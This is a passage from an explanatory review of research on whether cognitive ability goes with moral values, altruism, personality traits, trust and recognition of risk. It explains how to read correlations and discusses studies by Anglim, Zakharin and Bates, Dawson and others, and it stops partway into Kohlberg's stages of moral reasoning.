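# Cognitive ability, moral values, altruism and the recognition of risk

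## What the studies measure and how to read a correlation

Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is what performance on many different mental tests has in common, which researchers treat as one trait that people have more or less of. People who quickly find the rule in a series of shapes, for example, also tend to know more words and hold longer strings of digits in memory. Psychologists and economists have long asked whether people with more cognitive ability hold better moral values, make more sacrifices for others, and see dangers more accurately. Philosophers ask more broadly whether intelligence would bring good values with it in any mind, human or otherwise.

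Moral values are what a person holds to be right or important, and they are easily confused with kindness. Imagine a hospital manager who gives wise answers when colleagues bring her ethical cases, feels little for the patients, and sits on a charity's board because the other members can promote her. She would score high on a test of moral reasoning and look good in a survey of volunteering, but a researcher could not learn from either how little she cares or whether she would notice an infection spreading through a ward. A finding that people with higher cognitive ability do better in one of these respects does not show that they do better in the others.

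### How researchers test ability

Psychologists test different parts of cognitive ability separately. Fluid ability is reasoning with new material. The standard test uses matrices, which are grids of figures with one empty cell, and the test-taker works out the pattern and picks the missing piece. Crystallised ability is acquired knowledge and vocabulary, and is tested mostly with questions about the meaning of words. Welsh (2022), in *What is the CRT?*, tested both, along with memory, speed, spatial and numerical ability, in 301 people who each took part for about five hours. Studies of morality often use much shorter tests. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, gave Belgian students 12 minutes to work on 45 logic problems, and gave online participants in North America a ten-word vocabulary quiz. Short tests like these are reasonable substitutes for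 a long battery, though a study that uses only vocabulary is partly measuring schooling.

Armies test far more people than any laboratory does. For decades, Sweden gave nearly all its young men an ability test at conscription, and researchers have since matched the scores to population records. Where no such test exists, researchers use school exams, because the two kinds of score are closely correlated. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, cite a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect agreement) between the American military's aptitude battery and the ACT, a college entrance exam.

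School grades are a worse proxy, because self-discipline and patience raise them too. *Too smart to be selfish?* (Chen, Chiu and colleagues, 2012) covers students at one American university who took part in an experiment on sharing money. Students with higher marks on the maths part of the SAT, another entrance exam, gave more away, but those with higher grade averages gave less, so ability alone cannot explain both results. The registrar held SAT scores for only 86 of the 186 students, so the groups behind the two results also differ. Effort affects ordinary ability tests as well, since some people try hard even when nothing depends on the score and others do not. This is a particular problem when studying altruism, because someone who tries hard to oblige a researcher may also describe herself as helpful, and the two scores will then rise together for a reason that has little to do with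 intelligence.

Researchers in this field often use cognitive reflection as a proxy for cognitive ability, although the two are different. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a tempting first answer, and researchers measure it with short puzzles. One puzzle asks how much a hammer costs if a drill and the hammer cost $330 together and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. The tempting answer is $30, but the correct answer is $15. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), 67% of the 4,407 people given the puzzle online answered $30 and 26% answered $15.

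Researchers disagree about whether such puzzles measure anything beyond ability. Meyer and colleagues, a team of both believers and sceptics, compared eight puzzles with eight maths questions of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. Puzzle scores predicted people's arithmetic less well than the maths scores did, but they better predicted beliefs about religion and the paranormal, choices about delay and risk, and performance on trick questions without any maths. The team then told people which puzzles they had got wrong and let them try again. Once people no longer had to spot the trap, their corrected scores behaved more like ordinary maths scores. But *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022) pooled earlier studies and found no separate factor of reflection. General intelligence and numerical ability together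 accounted for 69% of the variation in puzzle scores.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Meyer and colleagues compared their puzzles with a maths test rather than a full intelligence battery, so their evidence that reflection differs from maths ability is stronger than their evidence that it differs from general ability. In Welsh's sample the puzzles overlapped heavily with ability, correlating 0.63 with fluid ability, 0.47 with numerical ability and 0.41 with crystallised ability. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) note that slow answers are only slightly more often right than quick ones (a correlation of 0.18), which casts some doubt on whether the puzzles measure stopping to think. They also note that many people have by now seen the three original puzzles. It is safest to treat any result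 based on these puzzles as concerning a mix of ability and habit.

Numeracy is skill in using numbers, especially probabilities and proportions. A numerate person knows, for example, that a 1-in-20 risk is greater than a 3% risk. Numeracy too overlaps with cognitive ability, and it depends a good deal on schooling. It matters most in studies of risk, because a person who misreads a percentage can look reckless or timid without being either.

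### Four kinds of evidence about values and kindness

Altruism is benefiting others at a cost to oneself. Prosocial behaviour is broader and includes any voluntary act that benefits others, whatever its motive. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, reviewed 273 articles on these subjects from four leading psychology journals and found a definition in only 70. Among scholars who do define altruism, some require an unselfish motive and others only a cost to the giver. The reviewers give the example of an employee who compliments the boss in the hope of promotion. The compliment is prosocial because it makes the boss feel better, but it is not altruistic under definitions that require an unselfish motive.

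The difference between a kind act and an altruistic motive matters especially in studies of intelligence, because a more intelligent person may simply be better at seeing when kindness will benefit her. A researcher who only counted kind acts would then mistake her self-interest for altruism. Nobody can observe motives directly, so researchers use indirect measures.

Self-description is the easiest measure to collect. People rate how well a sentence such as "I go out of my way to help others" fits them. The rating reflects both how a person behaves and how she likes to see herself. Ability could affect either part, because an abler respondent may know herself better or may see more quickly which answer looks good.

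Studies measure stated values by asking questions about what is right, such as how much loyalty matters or, in the dilemma studies, whether one may kill one person to save five. People can answer such questions carefully and still live quite differently. Bostyn and colleagues concede this about their own dilemmas, which offer only a few options, each with a certain outcome, and in which the choice has no real consequences.

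Economists prefer to measure altruism with choices that cost the chooser money, above all the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say. In the basic version that Chen and colleagues ran, the sum was $10. They also measured social value orientation with nine smaller divisions. In each, one option gives the chooser the most money, another gives the two people the most in total, and another gives the chooser the widest lead over the other person. Across all nine, a student could keep at most $1.06 and at least $0.94, a difference of 12 cents, and only one student in four received any money. Stakes this small make the divisions a weak measure of costly choice. Students with better grades were more generous in these small divisions but less generous when the sum was $10.

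Recorded behaviour includes donations on tax returns, votes and criminal convictions. People are not performing for an experimenter, and the stakes are those of ordinary life. However, the records do not show people's motives or opportunities. A gift of $1,000 is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one, and conviction records include only the offenders whom the police caught.

### Taking a risk and seeing one

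Risk attitude is how willing a person is to accept a gamble when she knows the odds. Recognition of risk is how accurately a person judges whether a harm will happen and how bad it would be. Suppose two neighbours drive to work over an icy hill on a morning when one car in a hundred slides off the road. Anna knows the odds and goes anyway, because she would rather take the risk than lose a day's pay. Ben believes the odds are one in a hundred thousand. They behave identically, but Anna is bold and recognises the danger, while Ben underestimates it and may be a timid man who would have stayed at home had he known the real odds.

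A laboratory gamble with the odds printed on it measures only attitude to risk, and even attitude is hard to isolate. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), attributes the apparent link between low ability and caution to mistakes. If a task allows more errors towards caution than towards daring, people who answer carelessly will look cautious. To measure recognition of risk, a researcher needs to compare people's judgements with a fact, such as an accident rate or whether a forecast event happened.

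### Reading r

Most findings on these subjects are correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures the strength of a straight-line relation between two measures and runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, researchers express each person's two scores as distances from the average in standard deviations (SD, the usual unit of spread; 15 points on an IQ scale), multiply the two distances, and average the products across everyone. When people who are above average on one measure are mostly above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is *r*. Liu and colleagues point out that an average of products doesn't correspond to anything a layperson can see or feel, and they recommend converting *r* into a probability.

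The psychologist William Dunlap proposed a simple way of doing this in 1994. Pick two people at random. Provided that both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the abler of the two also scores higher on the trait is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At *r* = 0 this is a coin toss. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives the values for other correlations: 53% at *r* = 0.1 and 60% at *r* = 0.3. For a negative correlation the figure falls below half by the same amount, so that *r* = −0.1 means 47%.

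The best guess for a person's position on the trait is *r* times their position on ability, with both measured in SD from the average. At *r* = 0.1, someone 2 SD above average in ability (an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 reaches) should be about 0.2 SD above average on the trait. But people with an IQ of 130 differ from one another on the trait almost as much as the whole public does, and 42% of them fall below the public's average.

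| *r* | Chance that the abler of two people scores higher on the trait | Expected trait score of a person 2 SD above average in ability | Share of such people who are below average on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | +0.1 SD | 46% |
| 0.1 | 53% | +0.2 SD | 42% |
| 0.2 | 56% | +0.4 SD | 34% |
| 0.3 | 60% | +0.6 SD | 26% |
| 0.5 | 67% | +1.0 SD | 12% |

Whether a correlation of 0.1 is small depends on what it is compared with. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) lists several correlations for comparison. The average published effect in social psychology is about 0.21, which is probably too high because journals favour striking results. The effect of antihistamines on a runny nose is equivalent to a correlation of 0.11. The correlation between sex and weight is 0.26, with men weighing more, and the correlation between height and weight is 0.44.

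Funder and Ozer also warn against the common habit of squaring *r* and calling the result the percentage of variation "explained". They give the example of a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime, winning 5 cents if the nickel lands heads and 10 cents if the dime does. The nickel correlates 0.45 with the winnings and the dime 0.89. Squaring these gives 20% and 80%, which suggests that the dime matters four times as much, although it is worth only twice as much. Dismissing a correlation of 0.1 because it explains "only 1%" of the variation likewise makes it look smaller than it is.

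Researchers disagree about how much weight a correlation of 0.1 deserves. Funder and Ozer consider it small for any single event but think it may be important when its effects add up over many events. Primbs and colleagues (2022), responding to a similar argument from another team, worry that this reasoning could be used to call every small effect important, and they want each effect compared with others of its kind. For ability and altruism, the weight depends on how the correlation is used. A correlation of 0.1 is useless for choosing a babysitter by her test scores, but a charity that could sort a million households by ability would notice the difference in donations.

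### Why the printed figure can be off

A reported correlation tends to be weaker than the real one, because measures are noisy. The reliability of a measure is the share of the spread in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from luck, mood or bad wording. A reliability of 1 would mean no noise at all. On average, the correlation that researchers observe is

*r* observed = *r* true × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

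If the true correlation between ability and generosity is 0.2, the ability test has a reliability of 0.8, and a one-off choice in a game has a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation will be 0.2 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.13. Those reliabilities are plausible. The short ability tests that Bostyn and colleagues used had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.77, and a single decision is less reliable than a test with 45 questions.

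Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the correlation that perfect measures would have shown. Meyer and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.75 between their reflection puzzles and their maths test, and estimated the true correlation at 0.88. The corrected figure is an inference, though, and they admit that their strongest claims depend heavily on the correction. A correlation close to zero also stays close to zero after correction, because the correction only multiplies it.

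Chance can push a measured correlation above or below the true one. With 200 participants the margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so a study of that size is too small to distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 from zero. Bostyn and colleagues chose samples of just over 200 for two of their studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. They would have needed nearly 800 participants for the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

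Student samples can also distort correlations because they have a restricted range of ability. A university that admits people on exam results has already turned away most applicants of modest ability, and smaller differences in ability make its correlation with other traits weaker. If ability varies half as much on campus as among the public, a correlation of 0.2 among the public drops to about 0.1 among the students. Selection can also create a correlation that does not exist outside the university. If a college admits only applicants who have either top marks or a long record of volunteering, nearly all its students with ordinary marks will be volunteers, and ability and helpfulness will be negatively correlated on that campus. Much of the evidence comes from student samples. The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment were all taking economics classes at one university, and the two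 student groups that Bostyn and colleagues tested had an average age under 19 and were more than four-fifths women.

### From correlation to cause

Even a real, well-measured correlation between ability and kindness does not establish that ability makes people kinder. A third factor may influence both, which is called confounding. For example, wealthy parents can pay for better schools and may also raise their children to give to charity. If parental income correlates 0.3 with ability and 0.3 with giving, and is the only link between them, ability and giving will correlate 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) even though neither affects the other.

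Mediation can look the same in the data, but here the cause does have an effect, through an intermediate step. For example, ability helps people stay in education longer, and education leads them to vote. If each link has a strength of 0.3, the correlation between ability and voting is again 0.09.

The distinction matters because researchers routinely "control for" education or income, meaning that they compare people with the same amount of it. If education is a confounder, this removes a false relation, but if it is a mediator, the same calculation removes a real effect of ability, and researchers may then wrongly report that ability has no effect. Education is probably both, because schooling raises test scores and higher scores open the way to more schooling. The timing of a test helps a little. Income at 40 cannot have caused a test score at 18, but childhood circumstances could have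 influenced both.

Comparing twins or siblings deals with part of the problem. Researchers test whether differences between members of the same family go together, for instance whether the more able of two sisters also gives more. Anything the sisters share, such as their parents' income or the neighbourhood they grew up in, cannot explain a difference between them. Comparing identical twins also rules out inherited causes, because they have practically all their genes in common, whereas ordinary siblings share only about half of the genes on which people differ. If a correlation found among the public also holds within families, shared family background did not produce it. If it disappears within families, something the family shares is the more likely explanation.

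It is not the only explanation, however. Siblings have different illnesses, teachers and friends, and any of these can confound a comparison between them. One sibling can also influence the other, for example by persuading her to vote, and so hide a difference that ability would have made. Because siblings resemble one another in ability, the gaps between them are small, and measurement error makes up more of each gap. With a test of reliability 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between siblings' scores, the difference between two siblings has a reliability of only 0.6. For identical twins whose scores correlate 0.7, it is 0.33. A real relation can therefore shrink within families. The comparison also does not rule out mediation, since the abler sister may give more only because she went to university and earns more.

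### Above the human range

These correlations come from studies of people, nearly all of whom have IQs near the average. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so a sample of a thousand contains one or two. The straight line that *r* describes is therefore based almost entirely on people below that level, and researchers have little evidence on whether it continues, flattens or reverses above it. The IQ scale ranks people against one another, so a score of 130 means doing better than about 98% of the population. It doesn't extend to minds far beyond any human one, because there is no population in which to rank them.

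Measuring a wider range of human ability would do little to show whether ability leads to kindness in other kinds of minds, because able and less able people have so much in common. They have all been children who depended on others, most of them feel pity, and they live under laws that punish theft. If abler people are kinder, it may be only because ability builds on this shared background, for example by making it easier for someone who already cares about a neighbour to see what the neighbour needs. A mind without that background could be far abler and no kinder. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Because the thesis is about possible minds in general, its defenders can consistently accept even a strong positive correlation among humans.

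## Questionnaires on values, character and trust

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to learn about people's values and character, so they provide some of the largest samples in this field. Two recent studies used them to relate cognitive ability to moral values, with seemingly contradictory results. People with higher cognitive ability scored higher on concern for others in an Australian study, but lower on every moral value measured in a British one.

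### The Australian and British studies

Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, analysed the answers of 15,552 Australian adults who took tests of verbal ability and abstract reasoning as part of a job application. The applicants also filled in a questionnaire by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who argues that people in all cultures recognise the same ten basic values. The applicants read 57 short descriptions of a person who values something, such as making her own decisions, and rated how much that person was like them.

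Applicants with higher ability scored higher on benevolence (helping others, mainly people close to them), universalism (tolerance and concern for everyone) and self-direction (independence). They scored lower on security, tradition and conformity. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes all these relations as weak. In a sample this large, even a correlation of 0.02 can be distinguished from zero, so a relation can be well established and still make almost no practical difference.

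Crystallised ability, which the verbal test measured, was more closely related to values than fluid ability was. According to Hedrih, fluid ability was related only to security and tradition, which people with lower scores valued more. If reasoning led people to care more about others, applicants who were good at abstract reasoning should have scored higher on benevolence and universalism, but they did not. Verbal ability may be related to values because people pick up tolerant values from the same teachers and books that enlarge their vocabulary.

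The British study is smaller but reports stronger relations. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, tested 1,320 people with the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire is based on the theory that moral judgements grow out of several basic intuitions, called foundations. It covers six: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well statements describe them or their opinions. Care and equality are called "individualising" because they protect individual people, and the other four are called "binding" because they hold groups together.

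*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Zakharin and Bates ran the study twice. In the first round, 802 people answered the moral questions, and 463 of them returned about two weeks later for tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In the second round, 857 new participants completed both parts in one session, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Both rounds gave almost the same results, so dropout from the first round is unlikely to explain them.

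| Relation with general ability | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Binding foundations | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Individualising foundations | −0.19 | −0.18 |

These coefficients can be read much like correlations, but they come from statistical models that allow for noise in the tests, so the plain correlations between scores would be weaker. With a correlation of −0.25, the abler of two randomly chosen people would endorse the binding foundations more strongly than the other 42% of the time, compared with 44% for a correlation of −0.18.

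Zakharin and Bates had compared four predictions. Ability might have no relation to the foundations, strengthen all of them, weaken all of them, or strengthen the individualising ones while weakening the binding ones. The third prediction, which they call the Morality Suppression Model, fitted best. Under this model, moral convictions rest on quick emotional reactions, and people who are good at analysis are more inclined to question those reactions.

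### Raw and centred ratings

Both results can be true because researchers can score a values questionnaire in two ways. A raw score is the average of a person's ratings for the statements about one value. A centred score is that average minus the person's average rating across all the statements. Raw scores measure how strongly someone endorses a value, while centred scores measure how strongly they endorse it relative to their other values.

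Two people might rate care, equality, authority and purity on a scale from 1 to 5. Person A gives all four a 5. Person B gives care and equality a 4 but authority and purity a 2.

| | Care | Equality | Authority | Purity | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, raw | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A, centred | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| B, centred | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |

B endorses care less than A does, but ranks it higher among B's own values. If people who answer like B have higher average ability than people who answer like A, a researcher who uses raw scores will report that more able people endorse all four values less. A researcher who centres the same answers will report that they are more attached to care and equality and less attached to authority and purity.

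The signs of the published results suggest which method each team used. One person's centred ratings always add up to zero, so ability cannot be negatively related to every value at once when ratings are centred. Zakharin and Bates found negative relations with all six foundations, so they almost certainly used raw ratings. Anglim and Marty probably centred theirs, because they found both positive and negative relations, which centring tends to produce, and Schwartz advises researchers to centre ratings from his questionnaire. However, raw ratings can also produce mixed signs.

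If they did, the two studies do not conflict. A rough calculation with the British coefficients supports this. It assumes that every foundation follows the coefficient for its group and that people's ratings vary equally on all six. In the first round, the average relation with ability across the six foundations is about −0.22. Care and equality are 0.03 above that average, and the binding foundations are 0.02 below it. In the second round, they are 0.05 above and 0.02 below. Abler people in Britain therefore also placed care and equality slightly above their other moral values, as the Australian result would suggest, even though they endorsed them less than other people did. The difference in ranking is too small to notice in daily life.

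If Anglim and Marty used raw ratings after all, the studies do disagree about concern for others, and the reason must lie in the samples or the questionnaires. Schwartz's questionnaire includes pleasure, power and achievement, which few people would call moral, so a high centred score for benevolence can mean that someone values helping people more than being rich. The British respondents rated only moral values, so centring their scores would compare care with values such as loyalty and purity. The British statements on equality are also mostly about everyone having similar incomes or resources. A person could reject them and still feel strongly that the law should treat everyone alike.

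Which score matters more depends on what a person has to choose between. Suppose an official tells A and B to turn away a family in need. A believes as firmly in authority as in care and may obey, while B will probably help the family. But if helping only means giving up a free evening, respect for authority is irrelevant, and A's stronger feeling about care may make A more likely to help. Neither study shows that abler people care more about others in absolute terms, and the British one suggests they care slightly less.

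The studies agree that abler people value tradition and authority less, whichever scoring method is used. Similarly, Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues report in *Bound together for God and country* that people who think less analytically endorse the binding foundations more, though their study concerns how people like to think, not how well they can. Questionnaires cannot show whether this makes abler people's values *better*. Readers will disagree about that, because some think that obedience and purity have excused a great deal of cruelty and others think that they hold families and countries together.

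### Agreement, age and applying for a job

The British result may reflect agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they are shown. If people with lower test scores do this more, and agreeing always raises the score for a foundation, then ability will be negatively related to every foundation even if ability has nothing to do with morality. Abler respondents might also read the statements more literally. Someone who can think of exceptions to "one should always relieve suffering" may give it a 4 where another person gives it a 5, without being any less likely to help.

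Centring removes most of this bias, because a person who agrees with everything also has a high average. However, researchers still cannot tell whether the high average reflected bias or strong feeling. A better questionnaire would include statements that count against a foundation when people agree with them, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. Agreement bias cannot explain everything that Zakharin and Bates found, because it should affect all the foundations about equally. Ability was more strongly related to the binding foundations, and verbal ability had an additional negative relation to purity alone.

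Age may account for a little of the difference. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, by Zakharin and Bates, found in samples of 835 Americans and 1,659 Britons that older people endorse the binding foundations more, with a gap of about 0.75 SD between the youngest and the oldest. Fluid ability declines from the mid-twenties. If age correlates 0.2 with the binding foundations and −0.2 with test scores, it will produce a correlation of −0.04 between them. That is about a sixth of the correlation Zakharin and Bates found between test scores and the binding foundations, and it does not help explain their result for care and equality.

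In the Australian study, Anglim and Marty's respondents were job applicants, and abler applicants may be better at guessing which answers an employer will like. Benevolence is attractive in a colleague, so some of its relation with ability could come from good self-presentation. But many employers presumably like conformity too, and the abler applicants claimed less of it. They may have guessed that employers wanted independent thinkers, but the simpler explanation is that they described themselves fairly honestly.

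A much larger body of data suggests that self-presentation matters little here. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, pooled 272 samples totalling 162,636 people. Ability correlated −0.02 with agreeableness, the broad trait that includes kindness and cooperation, in 11 high-stakes samples, where people were usually applying for jobs. The correlation was 0.01 in low-stakes samples. If able applicants exaggerated their kindness more than other applicants did, the correlation should have been higher in the high-stakes samples.

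### Kindness and honesty as personality traits

Personality questionnaires avoid the problem of ranking values, because respondents describe what they are generally like instead of what they believe in. Anglim and colleagues combined results from four widely used questionnaires, each of which divides character in a slightly different way. For agreeableness as a whole, the correlation with ability was 0.00 in 109,984 people. The narrower traits closest to kindness and honesty had these correlations:

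| Trait | Questionnaire | Correlation with ability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Big Five Aspect Scales | 0.10 | 3,044 |
| Politeness | Big Five Aspect Scales | 0.03 | 3,044 |
| Compassion | Big Five Inventory–2 | 0.01 | 1,477 |
| Altruism | NEO | −0.07 | 28,635 |
| Tender-mindedness | NEO | −0.05 | 28,635 |
| Altruism | HEXACO | −0.01 | 29,659 |
| Honesty-humility | HEXACO | 0.02 | 32,165 |

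Honesty-humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Only the lack of greed had a correlation with ability clearly above zero, and it was just 0.06.

These results suggest that abler people describe themselves as about as kind as other people do. The first row gives some support to the view that intelligence makes people kinder, with a correlation of 0.10, or about 0.12 after allowing for noise in the measures. But it rests on only ten samples, which differed a good deal from one another, and the researchers' estimates imply that the relation would be zero or negative in roughly one population in six. The other compassion scale shows no relation with ability, and the correlation for altruism in the NEO, which comes from nine times as many people, is negative. The abler of two people has a 53% chance of scoring higher on the first compassion scale and a 48% chance of scoring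 higher on altruism in the NEO.

The negative figure for altruism also seems to conflict with the Australian study. Where researchers had tested both kinds of ability, NEO altruism correlated −0.08 with crystallised ability and −0.03 with fluid ability. Verbal ability therefore goes with slightly less altruism on a personality questionnaire but slightly more benevolence on Schwartz's. Either centring or the different wording would explain why the signs differ. In either case, a researcher could get a positive or a negative result by choosing the questionnaire.

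Sex differences and curved relationships probably don't explain these near-zero averages. Women describe themselves as more agreeable than men do, but comparing people of the same sex changed the correlation between ability and agreeableness by only about 0.02. Anglim and colleagues also looked for curved relationships between ability and personality, such as kindness rising with ability up to some level and then falling, and found almost no sign of them.

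The relation with tradition appears here too. Openness to values, meaning a readiness to re-examine social, political and religious beliefs, correlated 0.16 with ability, and unconventionality correlated 0.11. Both correlations are larger than any for kindness or honesty. In these questionnaires, ability is more strongly related to people's willingness to question the values around them than to how much they care about others.

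### Manipulative and callous people

Researchers have also studied people who exploit others, often by looking at three traits together known as the "dark triad": psychopathy (callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour), narcissism (a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate) and Machiavellianism (cold, calculated manipulation). These traits could plausibly go with either higher or lower cognitive ability. Intelligence may make exploitation more rewarding, because a clever person can deceive others and escape the consequences. But people may also turn to manipulation because they lack the ability to succeed by honest means.

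O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, called the first idea the "evil genius" hypothesis and the second the "compensatory" hypothesis, and found little support for either. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, excluding prisoners and psychiatric patients, the average correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.03. Machiavellianism's weak relation with ability varied by group, from positive among students (0.08) to negative in the general population (−0.04).

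Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, came to the same conclusion from 143 studies. The studies of psychopathy are especially useful because many of them used a checklist that a trained assessor fills in from an interview and the person's records, rather than self-description. Michels found one small negative relation, between ability and the part of psychopathy that consists of impulsive behaviour and a criminal history. Psychopathy as a whole, which also includes a lack of remorse and empathy, had no meaningful relation with ability, although we would expect a negative one if high intelligence protected people against callousness.

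The link between narcissism and cognitive ability is less settled. Michels pooled 192 results for psychopathy but only 15 each for narcissism and Machiavellianism. In a sample of 701 people, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies online, found that IQ correlated −0.20 with narcissism and −0.24 with sadism, but only −0.02 with Machiavellianism. One sample should not outweigh the pooled results, but with so few studies of narcissism, it is a reason to keep the question open.

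### Empathy and moral identity as explanations

*Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?* starts from a positive relation between intelligence and prosociality and tries to explain it. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019) gave 518 Chinese undergraduates a matrix test of fluid ability and asked how often they helped various kinds of people. The students also answered questions about their empathy and their moral identity, which is how much being a moral person is part of someone's self-image. Students with higher fluid ability reported more helping.

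The researchers then ran a mediation analysis and concluded that moral identity, concern for people in trouble, and the habit of imagining another person's point of view could account for the relation between ability and helping. The last is the most natural candidate, because working out what somebody else thinks is partly an intellectual task. A student has to notice that a classmate is struggling before they can help.

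But Guo and colleagues measured everything in a single survey, and a mediation analysis of such data cannot show which characteristic causes which. Suppose that ability correlates 0.2 with empathy and empathy correlates 0.5 with helping. If ability increases empathy and empathy increases helping, the correlation between ability and helping will be 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. It would also be 0.1 if empathy made students help more and try harder on the test to please the researcher, or if helping people made students more empathetic and empathy made them try harder on the test. All three explanations predict the same correlations, so no analysis of those correlations can distinguish between them.

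A second difficulty is that the students rated their own empathy, moral identity and helpfulness. A student with a high opinion of herself may score well on all three, and empathy and moral identity will then seem to explain her helping when all three scores only reflect her self-image. To make a case for causation, researchers would need to count helpful acts instead of asking about them, and either measure empathy beforehand or increase it in a randomly chosen half of the students.

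The result also fits poorly with the personality data, in which self-described altruism was either unrelated to ability or slightly negatively related to it. However, Guo and colleagues asked about helping particular kinds of people, whereas the personality data measured a general trait. Their participants were also university students aged about 20, and selection into university can distort correlations.

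### Trust in other people

Trust seems to be related to ability more consistently, though it is only partly a moral matter. In 2026 Chris Dawson of the University of Bath published a study of more than 24,000 people in the United Kingdom who had taken cognitive tests and said whether they thought most people can be trusted or that you cannot be too careful. People with higher scores were more trusting. But the relation was only about half as strong among people who had grown up with disadvantages, according to the University of Bath, such as living in a household where nobody worked, growing up with one parent or in care, or having parents with few qualifications or low-status jobs.

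On average, people from disadvantaged homes also had lower test scores and trusted others less. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that both differences remained when Dawson compared people of the same age, sex and household income.

Dawson suggests that able people are quicker to learn whether trusting others benefits them. In a stable home and a safe neighbourhood, people who cooperate usually benefit, and a bright child will notice this. Where crime is common and institutions are unreliable, children have less opportunity to learn that cooperation is beneficial. He adds that early hardship may cause lasting stress and anxiety, which could prevent people from using their ability in social life. International data fit the first explanation, since the relation between ability and trust is much weaker in poorer countries than in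 rich ones.

If Dawson's first explanation is right, his finding reflects accuracy more than goodwill. Trusting strangers partly means estimating how often they cheat, and where they cheat often, a cautious person is correct. A con artist also benefits from judging accurately whom he can rely on. The finding would then be evidence that abler people judge those around them more accurately, and that accurate judgment makes people friendlier only where others are trustworthy.

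The University of Bath describes the relation between ability and trust among advantaged people as strong, but in the pooled personality data, trust as a character trait correlated only 0.04 with ability in 28,635 people. However, a survey question about "most people" measures something narrower than a character trait, and many of the pooled samples consist of students, who differ less from one another in ability than the public does. Dawson's data do not show that ability causes trust. Advantaged people with high ability are more likely to have gone to university and to live among others who have done well, and that experience could make them trusting whatever their test scores.

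### How well people describe themselves

Nearly all of these results depend on people knowing what they are like and being willing to admit it. Researchers can check self-reports of intelligence against test scores, and Anglim and colleagues cite a pooled correlation of about 0.33 between the two. People might judge their own kindness more accurately than that, since they see its effects every day, or less accurately, since they have a stronger motive to flatter themselves.

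Suppose that they are equally accurate and that their errors are unrelated to ability. A true correlation of 0.2 between ability and kindness would then appear in a questionnaire as about 0.07 (0.2 × 0.33). The near-zero results for personality are therefore equally compatible with a modest positive or a modest negative relation. A strong relation is unlikely, because a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.17, and none of the scales for kindness or honesty comes close to that in either direction.

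If the errors *are* related to ability, a small correlation may even have the wrong sign. O'Boyle and colleagues note that narcissists are especially poor at describing their own character and recommend asking people who know them. Friends and coworkers have less reason to flatter, but they may also be persuaded by someone who is good at explaining her actions.

Friends' reports are a weaker check on values than on character. A friend can say whether someone is generous but has only a vague idea of how that person ranks loyalty against equality, and the best evidence of what people believe is often what they say. Questionnaires are therefore a reasonable way to study what people endorse, for example, whether people with higher cognitive ability care less about tradition. They are a poor way to measure how much people would give up for those beliefs, because agreeing with a statement requires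 no sacrifice.

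## Tests of moral reasoning, moral dilemmas and moral opinions

A person can agree that promises matter without being able to explain why, or to say when it is right to break one. Psychologists who study moral reasoning therefore ask people for their reasons as well as their judgments. Reasoning is partly an intellectual skill, so cognitive ability seems more likely to help with moral reasoning than with kindness. For the same reason, a test of moral reasoning can easily end up measuring cognitive ability instead.

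### Kohlberg's stages and the Defining Issues Test

Most of this research goes back to Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who in the 1950s began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg was more interested in the reasons people gave than in their answers, and he sorted those reasons into six stages.

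| Stage | Kind of reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | Heinz will go to prison if he steals |
| 2 | Getting something in return | His wife would do the same for him |
| 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of others | A good husband would steal the drug |
| 4 | Keeping law and order | Society falls apart if people ignore the law |
| 5 | Protecting the rights that laws exist to serve | The law should put life before property |
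| 6 | Principles that anyone could accept | Nobody who might be the patient would put profit first |

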